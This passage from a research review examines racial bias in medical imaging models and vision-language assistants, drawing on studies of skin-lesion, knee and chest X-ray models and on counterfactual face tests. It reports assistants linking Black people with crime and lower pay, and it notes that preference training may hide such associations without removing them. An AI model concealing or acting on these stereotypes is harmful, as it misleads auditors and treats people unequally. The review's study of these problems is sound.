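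Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, tested whether equal numbers of pictures would produce equal accuracy by training one model on light skin and another on dark skin. Each set had 150 pictures of melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, two kinds of skin cancer, according to the review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025). The model for light skin was better at telling the two cancers apart on all four measures reported, but with sets this small, the gap could come from chance differences in picture quality or in how typical the lesions look.

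### What the dermatologists missed

The evidence for label bias comes from dermatologists' own judgments. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge the same photographs without seeing the biopsy results. Their majority vote caught 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin. Those figures are from the study's detailed results, but its main text gives 72% and 59%, which don't fit the significance test reported beside them.

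Like ModelDerm and DeepDerm, the dermatologists raised fewer false alarms on dark skin. Across all lesions, their labels were right about 66% of the time on light skin and 70% on dark skin. But their mistakes on dark skin were more often missed cancers, a problem that an audit of overall label accuracy would not have revealed.

Developers often train dermatology models on labels assigned by eye, and a model that copied those labels would call more cancers harmless on dark skin. Developers could correct the labels with biopsies, but not by adding more pictures labeled by eye.

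Doctors could miss cancers on dark skin without being prejudiced. Many of the cancers on dark skin were rare, and a photograph gives a doctor less information than an examination. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that cameras may record colour badly on dark skin and that redness is harder to see there. They also cite evidence that dermatology teaching materials contain few pictures of dark skin. If doctors miss these cancers because they saw too few such pictures, the label bias began as under-representation in their own training.

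### Skin tone or unfamiliar diseases?

More recent work places more emphasis on which diseases are in a model's training data. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four models by training a simple classifier on their unchanged embeddings. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight regardless of how many pictures it has.

A model trained on skin cancer pictures scored 0.62 when sorting familiar kinds of growth into eight classes, but only 0.21 when sorting pictures from SCIN, a collection dominated by conditions such as eczema and infections, into seven. On Daneshjou and colleagues' pictures, the gap between skin types ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across the four models but had no consistent direction, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

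The comparison exaggerates the difference, because guessing scores 0.5 on the cancer task, which has two possible answers, and only about 0.13 on the disease task, which has eight. The drop of 0.41 on unfamiliar diseases is 47% of the range between guessing and a perfect score on that task, while the cancer model's skin-tone gap of 0.14 is 28% of the range on the cancer task. The skin-tone gap is also the difference between the best and worst of three groups with 55 to 77 test pictures each, and chance alone would usually produce some gap between groups that small. The study can't establish how large the true gap is.

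A test without a classifier gives clearer evidence that the cancer model had not learned features that separate the SCIN conditions. Kunwor and colleagues checked how often a picture's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space shared its label. For the cancer model, the share was 42 percentage points above chance with familiar conditions but only 6 points above chance with unfamiliar ones. For DermLIP, a model trained on a broad range of dermatology pictures and text, it was 23 points above chance with the SCIN conditions.

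This is still under-representation, but of diseases instead of people. Kunwor and colleagues cite similar findings from 2025 by Rikhye and colleagues, who studied a private company's remote dermatology system and found that errors varied more with the type of condition than with the patient's demographic group. If a clinic's patients mostly have dark skin and come in with infections, collecting more pictures of cancer on dark skin would fix few of the model's failures. DermLIP reached 0.41 on SCIN with ten labelled examples per category, higher than the cancer model's 0.21 with the full training set.

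Recent tests still show gaps in accuracy between skin tones. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) combined earlier studies and found that AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. It attributes the gap to unbalanced training data, although a pooled gap can't identify a cause. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model since superseded, on 324 images with biopsy results. The model was significantly less accurate on melanoma in people with skin types III to VI. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) cautions that the effects of pigmentation can rarely be separated in the literature from those of the mix of lesions, the part of the body or how the image was taken.

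### Knee pain and a grade from the 1950s

The meaning of the labels on knee X-rays is in doubt, unlike that of labels a biopsy can correct. Doctors grade osteoarthritis, the breakdown of a joint, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may be adding to their pain, or the grade may not reflect all the damage inside the knee.

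Kellgren and Lawrence published the scale in 1957. Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), in *Classifications in Brief*, trace it to Kellgren's earlier work on rheumatism among coal miners in north-west England. Kellgren and Lawrence then tested how consistently observers could apply it, using X-rays of 85 people aged 55 to 64 from an urban population. Some American insurers now ask for the grade before they will pay for a knee replacement. The scale therefore defines which damage counts for patients in general, though it was developed from a narrow group of people.

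Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how a team that included the Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec tried a different label that year. They trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported, on a survey scored from 0 (worst) to 100. The network also learned to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, a secondary task which steered it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. The team trained it on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others, 16% of whom were Black.

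Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients', nearly all of whom were white. The researchers then estimated how much of that gap remained between patients whose knees looked equally bad:

share explained = 1 − (gap at equal severity / overall gap)

The gap was still 9.7 points after adjusting for severity with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which explained only 9% of the original gap. Using the network's prediction instead reduced the gap to 6.1 points and explained 43% of it. The uncertainty ranges for the two percentages, 3–16% and 33–56%, don't overlap.

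Another experiment separated the effect of the new label from the effect of who was in the training set. The researchers retrained the network without Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large sets that included them.

| Measure of severity | Black patients in training | Share explained, relative to the grade | Approximate share of the racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellgren–Lawrence grade | Not applicable | 1 | 9% |
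| Network trained on reported pain | None | 2.3 times | 21% |
| Network trained on reported pain | Included | 4.9 times | 44% |

Changing the label more than doubled the share explained, even when the network was trained without any Black patients. Including Black patients in the training data doubled it again. This is among the clearest evidence on racial bias that both explanations can be true at once, although the ratios are imprecise because the grade explained so little to begin with.

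The 43% figure may be too high. A network that can recognize a Black patient's knee could predict more pain for that patient without finding any damage, and this would also shrink the gap. The predictions were more informative than the grade within each racial group, so the network had not merely learned to detect race, but race may still have contributed to the 43%. The figure of about 21% is more reliable, since a network trained without Black patients could hardly have learned to link their race with pain.

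More than half of the racial gap in pain remained after accounting for the network's predictions, which explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. Leskovec therefore went too far in telling Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee." The researchers also couldn't say which features the network had used. The UNC School of Medicine's account of the study also cites psychological and social causes of pain, including stress from racism.

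The choice of label could still affect treatment. The team simulated a rule that offers surgery to people with both severe pain and severe damage. Among Black patients' knees, 11% qualified when the rule used the grade to measure damage and 22% when it used the network's score, with the same total number of knees counted as severely damaged.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Chest X-ray diagnoses are rarely confirmed by a test as reliable as a biopsy, and the cause of the racial gap in models that read these X-rays is still disputed. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for underdiagnosis, where a model labels a person who has a disease as healthy. They examined three large X-ray collections and a fourth that combined several sources. Models consistently underdiagnosed the groups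 that the researchers class as historically underserved by health services, including women, Black patients and poorer patients.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that biases in the datasets complicate such a finding. One difficulty is label noise. Software extracted most of the labels in these collections from radiologists' written reports. If doctors had overlooked disease in Black patients more often, a model trained on those labels would have learned to do the same. The test labels would contain the same omissions, so the measured rate of missed disease could be far from the true rate.

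The groups may also differ in how ill they are. Suppose a model catches 90% of advanced cases and 50% of early ones in both groups. If 80% of Group A's cases are advanced, the model misses 18% of that group's cases. If half of Group B's cases are advanced, it misses 30%. The model then underdiagnoses Group B even though it detects each stage equally well in both groups.

Correcting the labels would help with label noise, while adding pictures of early disease would help in the example of Groups A and B. Jones and colleagues argued in *No Fair Lunch* that the images and labels alone can't show which explanation is right. Follow-up scans or later diagnoses for a sample of patients from each group could help distinguish them. Alloula and colleagues found that balancing by race had little effect in two large chest X-ray models, so a simple shortage of pictures seems less likely, at least for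 those models.

### When a scan reveals the patient's race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that models can identify patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan, including chest X-rays. According to the summary in *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, the models still worked on scans from outside their training data, and differences in age or tissue density didn't explain their success. They could identify race even from images so degraded that experts no longer recognized them as medical scans. A doctor looking at the same scan therefore can't tell whether a model is using race.

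Detecting race doesn't by itself make a model's diagnoses worse. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, studied when it does. They use "subgroup separability" to mean how easily groups can be told apart in images, and measure it by AUC, which here is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The AUC for sex was 0.64 in retinal photographs and at least 0.98 in chest X-rays. It was 0.89 for light and dark skin in Fitzpatrick17k, and 0.94 and 0.95 for white and non-white patients in two chest X-ray collections.

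Their argument starts from the weighted average described earlier for hairstyles:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,a) p(a|x)

Here x is the image, y is the recorded diagnosis, a is the patient's group, and p(a|x) is the probability that the image comes from a patient in that group. As with the hairstyles, the model can learn a separate standard for each group only if the image reveals the group.

Suppose an X-ray indicates a 60% chance of disease in either of two groups, and a model diagnoses disease whenever it estimates the chance to be above 50%. The training records wrongly label a quarter of Group B's sick patients as healthy. If the model can tell the group from the X-ray, it learns a 60% chance for Group A but 0.75 × 60% = 45% for Group B, so it misses the disease in Group B. If it cannot tell the group and the groups are equally large, it learns the average, 52.5%, and correctly diagnoses the disease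 in both. But if Group B supplies 80% of the images, the average falls to 48% and the model misses the disease in both groups, so an audit comparing them would find no gap.

Jones and colleagues ran this experiment on five medical datasets, using age, sex, race or skin type to form 11 pairs of groups. They relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on unaltered labels. Accuracy fell significantly only where the AUC for identifying the group was above about 0.9. As that AUC rose, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

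The models also used group information differently depending on the labels. After training on altered labels, their embeddings contained more information about the group when the images contained more. Jones and colleagues found no significant link between the two after training on the original labels. So a model seems to use race mainly when the labels are biased so that race helps predict them.

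The experiment shows that label bias can create a racial gap in chest X-rays, but it doesn't show that label bias caused the gap Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. It removed diagnoses at random, whereas doctors are more likely to overlook unclear cases. It also treated the original labels as correct, although Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some of the datasets may already have contained underdiagnosis.

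Gaps persist in newer models trained on both X-rays and text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports differences by age, sex and race, with the largest by age. Underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a review, notes that disparities can be even wider for people in more than one disadvantaged group, such as Black women.

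In the 2025 tests, groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. If the models had learned too little about a group, both kinds of error should have been more common for that group. The pattern instead suggests that the models lean towards predicting "healthy" for some groups and "ill" for others. Skewed labels could cause this, but so could real differences in disease rates, which probably explain at least part of the gap between young and old.

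## Does the bias carry over into assistants built on these models?

Many people now use vision models through assistants that give written answers to questions about pictures. Many of these assistants contain CLIP or a similar model. But a racial association in CLIP may not appear in the assistant's answers, and an assistant can learn associations that CLIP doesn't have.

### How an assistant is put together

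*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) tested LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4, four assistants from 2023 that were built as research projects and share a basic design. An image encoder, such as CLIP's, turns the picture into embeddings. A connecting module converts these into a form that a language model can process, and the language model, already trained on large amounts of text, writes the answer. Developers usually train the combination on millions of captioned pictures and then on examples of instructions with good answers. Companies often add preference training, which makes the assistant more likely to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly, and may train it to decline some questions.

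A racial association can enter or disappear at any of these stages. Suppose an encoder places pictures of Black men slightly closer to the word "prisoner" than it places pictures of white men. The language model may strengthen the link if its training text contained the same stereotype. Preference training may then teach the assistant to reply that it can't judge anyone from a photograph, which hides the link without removing it.

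The language model could also introduce bias even when the encoder is neutral. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) found that in five models, expectations learned from text could override what a picture showed. Its tests weren't about race, but a racial stereotype could enter an answer the same way.

Visible bias can also change at the last step, when the model generates its answer. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) describes a method that draws on counterfactual versions from several racial groups during this step. Measured racial bias fell by 48% on average, and a drop like this doesn't require any change to the encoder.

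### Ten encoders and one language model

*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more biased encoder produces a more biased assistant. The researchers built ten assistants that differed only in their version of CLIP, the encoder. All ten used Phi-3 as the language model, and the researchers trained only the connector between it and the encoder, using the same data each time.

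They chose the ten encoders from a set of 29 because they were about equally accurate but differed in bias. Matching them on accuracy was sensible because Ghate and colleagues found that better-performing CLIP models often have stronger social associations, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

Ramos and colleagues measured each encoder's bias in two ways. They measured its accuracy gap by comparing how often it ranked the right caption among its five best matches for different groups. They measured its association bias by giving it descriptions that mentioned no group and checking which groups were over-represented among the 1,000 best-matching faces. They then measured the finished assistants' accuracy gaps in answering questions and writing captions, and how strongly the answers and captions depended on the gender or skin tone of the people pictured.

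None of the 28 correlations between an encoder's bias and its assistant's bias was statistically significant. The strongest, at 0.61, was between an encoder's ethnic bias and its assistant's skin-tone bias. An encoder that did better on lighter-skinned people didn't reliably produce an assistant with the same bias.

The study compared only ten models, so it could easily have missed a real link. In a sample that small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the study would miss a true correlation of 0.5 roughly seven times in ten. A single score is also a poor summary of an encoder's bias. Across all 29 encoders, skin-tone bias on the whole picture collection had almost no correlation with skin-tone bias on the sports pictures (−0.08) and only a weak one with bias on the music pictures (0.15).

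The study tested only whether more biased encoders produce more biased assistants, so even a true correlation of zero wouldn't mean that the assistants were free of the encoders' bias. If all ten encoders linked Black men with crime to a similar degree, all ten assistants could inherit the link, while the small differences among the assistants were unrelated to those among the encoders.

Ramos and colleagues think the differences disappeared because training the connector to suit one fixed language model made the assistants' embeddings alike. For each model, they measured how similar the embeddings of every pair of pictures were, then compared the results across models. Average agreement between models rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it, where 1 is perfect. But the encoders were chosen for their different levels of bias, so the high agreement before training suggests that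 the measure may not be sensitive to the features relevant to bias. Repeating the experiment with a language model that also changes during training would test the explanation better.

The link is clearer when a model is used without further training. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared associations in the embeddings of models such as CLIP with those models' results when searching for pictures or captions, and found strong evidence that bias carried over. A photo search that uses CLIP directly is therefore more likely to reproduce CLIP's associations than an assistant with several further stages of training.

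### Near-identical scenes

Fraser and Kiritchenko tested finished assistants with pictures made to differ only in the person's race and gender. They used the image generator Midjourney to make four versions of each of 50 everyday scenes, one with a Black man, one with a Black woman, one with a white man and one with a white woman. They call the 200 pictures PAIRS.

Ten of the scenes could suggest a crime. For example, a person opening a window might be a burglar or the owner of the house. The researchers asked each assistant three times per picture to choose between the two readings, and scored an innocent answer as 1, a criminal one as −1 and anything else as 0. None of the four assistants' average scores differed significantly between Black and white people. Refusals don't explain this, because the assistants declined only 7% to 22% of these questions.

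On questions about social status, however, mPLUG-Owl and InstructBLIP rated white people significantly higher than Black people across 20 neutral scenes. All four assistants tended to place white people in the suburbs and Black people in the inner city, though the difference was significant only in some cases. Differences in answers about education and about who was the boss were small and mixed.

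The researchers then gave the assistants open-ended requests about the same ten crime scenes, such as asking for a story about the picture, and looked for words that appeared unusually often with one group. Three scenes showed clear bias against Black men or Black women. In the courtroom scene, two assistants linked the Black man with crime and two linked the Black woman with it, but none did so for either white person. When the picture showed a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four assistants used crime-related words for the Black man and none did for the white woman, whom mPLUG-Owl described as a hard worker. It is reasonable to call someone in a prison uniform a prisoner, so it is the lack of that label for the white woman that suggests bias.

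These examples are weaker evidence than a statistical test, and some point the other way. Three assistants also linked the white man in the jumpsuit with crime, and miniGPT-4 treated only the white man in a ski mask as a criminal. But the forced-choice test was weak too, because it had only 20 pictures of each race and its average would hide a bias against Black people in one scene if another scene had the opposite bias.

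### Changing only the face

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on more recent models in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used an image editor to give each person ten faces, covering five racial groups and two genders. The edits were meant to leave clothes, background and lighting unchanged.

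Researchers showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus and Llama 3.2 90B two versions of a photograph and asked which person earned more. The models often chose white men and rarely chose Black women. Averaged over all pairs of race and gender groups, Gemini's results were 43 percentage points from an even split, so the favoured group was chosen about 93% of the time. When the question was whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching, the distance fell to 18 points.

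When a model has to pick one of two people, a slight lean can produce the same choice every time, so Gemini's high figure for income doesn't necessarily reflect a large expected difference in pay. Chen and colleagues also discarded 19.2% of the comparisons across the tests, mostly because a model refused to answer, so the results cover only the questions that the models answered.

In a more realistic task, the models were given a portrait and a short biography and had to recommend a salary. Changing only the face could change the salary, but the size and direction of the racial gaps varied with the model and the occupation. Some models recommended much lower pay for non-white chief executives, while in other occupations the gap shrank or reversed.

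*VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) had used ordinary photographs, in which clothing and setting varied. When Gemini guessed salaries from them, its answers for Black people diverged from its overall pattern by 19.4 on a standard measure, compared with 3.9 for the matched, edited photographs. For guesses about education, the edited photographs gave the larger divergence, 4.9 against 2.5. Matching therefore matters because context can create an apparent racial gap or hide one, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

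An embedded norm explains the income choices better than under-representation does, because under-representation should make guesses about Black women erratic rather than consistently low. But the test can't show whether the norm came from captions, from text about who earns what, or from later training. The editing may also have changed a person's apparent age or expression.

### Five ways to ask the same question

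The wording of a question can also change the result. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRAS, a test of bias by gender, race, age and skin tone. It pairs 5,010 faces with 100 personality traits that a photograph can't show, such as "honest" and "cruel". Each pair is tested with five versions of the question, from "Is the person in the image [trait]?" to "Can this person be described as [trait]?", which makes about 2.5 million questions per model.

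The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to "Yes", which can differ between groups even when the printed answer is "No" for everyone. For each of the four characteristics, they counted how many of the 100 traits showed a statistically significant difference between groups with at least one wording. A model's score is the average of those four counts. The five models scored between 98 and 100.

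Those scores sound worse than they are. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so with five independent wordings an unbiased model would still fail on

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of traits

Answers to similar wordings are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but a perfectly fair model would still not score zero. The score also counts differences without measuring their size, and with thousands of faces even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

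The direction of the differences is more informative. For each group, the table shows the percentage of 50 negative traits for which the group's average probability of "Yes" was above the overall average on at least one wording of the question. The last two columns use the ten-shade Monk skin tone scale and a separate set of faces.

| Model | White | Black | Middle Eastern | Shade 5 | Shade 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
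| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 58% | 26% | 92% | 2% | 98% |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 2% | 98% | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 4% | 46% | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 26% | 66% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| BLIP-2 (2.7B) | 98% | 84% | 100% | 8% | 90% |

All five models linked negative traits with Middle Eastern faces and with dark skin. The results for Black and white faces were less consistent, and the pattern reversed in PaliGemma 2 and BLIP-2. Malik and colleagues write that the pattern for dark skin held across shades 8 to 10, but BLIP-2's figure for shade 10 was only 10%.

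Unlike PAIRS, GRAS compares different people in different photographs. If the Middle Eastern people in the collection smiled less, or the darkest faces were more often in shadow, the models could have been responding to expression or lighting. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for facial expression.

### When the assistant declines to answer

Tests that ask a model directly about a person are becoming harder to run. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 52% of a sample of PAIRS questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 81%. In 2023, InstructBLIP had almost always answered. Declining is often the right response, but it leaves auditors with fewer answers to compare.

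Hirota and colleagues therefore made requests that had nothing to do with the person pictured. They attached a face from the FairFace dataset, said it was the user's own photo, and asked for a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a technical term or the answer to an exam question. They checked some of the models for refusals and found none. Across 20 models, the stories featured health workers more often for Black users and lawyers more often for white users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tended to give white users more technical explanations of physics terms.

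The stories' racial bias scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 16.8 for GPT-5 to 27.8 for the largest InternVL3.5 model. Chance could account for much of each score. With seven racial groups, an occupation that appears in N stories will have an average score of about 114/√N even if race has no effect. For an occupation in 50 of the 3,500 stories, that is 16, close to GPT-5's overall score. Shuffling the race labels at random and recalculating the scores would show how much of each score is due to chance.

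The four commercial models scored lower on average than the 16 open ones. In the stories, their average score for race and gender combined was 19, compared with 29 for the open models. Safety training may not explain the difference, since Gemma 3, an open model whose developers also report safety measures, often scored worse than open models without them. Hirota and colleagues suggest that companies' continued monitoring and updating may help, but they can't separate this from the effects of training data and preference training because most developers disclose too little about either.

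Models released since then are harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September, gives results for requests that combine text and images. These tests measure whether the model handles forbidden requests safely, not whether it treats racial groups alike. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from the same month, lists evaluations of political bias, election integrity and stereotypes in question answering. The stereotype evaluation, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, uses written questions. A model could do well on all these tests and still recommend a lower salary when a portrait shows a Black woman.

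### What a finding of no difference can mean

When a test finds no racial difference, the association may be absent, the assistant may be suppressing it in direct answers, or the test may have missed it. Suppose an assistant choosing between "burglar" and "homeowner" for a man at a window gives "burglar" a probability of 30% if he is Black and 10% if he is white. If it always prints the likelier answer, it will answer "homeowner" for both men, and a forced-choice test will find no difference. If it writes 100 stories about each man and chooses his role according to those probabilities, the Black man will be a burglar in about 30 stories and the white man in about 10.

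Reading the probabilities, as Malik and colleagues did, would reveal this difference. Larger sets of matched pictures would help detect small effects. Testing also needs several kinds of task, because a low bias score on one is weak evidence of a low score on the others. In Hirota and colleagues' tests, correlations between a model's bias scores on different tasks ranged from −0.11 to 0.21.

None of these tests shows where an association came from. Fraser and Kiritchenko conclude that the bias could originate in the encoder, the language model or the training that joins them, and their four assistants differed in all three. Researchers with access to the parts could swap them one at a time. If the racial gap stayed the same with a different encoder but changed with a different language model, the language model would be the more likely source. They could also replace the picture with a written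 description, such as "a Black man opening a window", to see whether the language model makes the association without an image. Finally, they could compare versions saved before and after preference training to see whether that training removed the association or only made the assistant less likely to express it.

Researchers with access to the training data could also count how often captions and instruction examples pair each group with crime or poverty, change those examples, and retrain the assistant. For most commercial assistants, only the developer can currently run such experiments. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that developers should disclose information about a system's supply chain and test the system under different design decisions.
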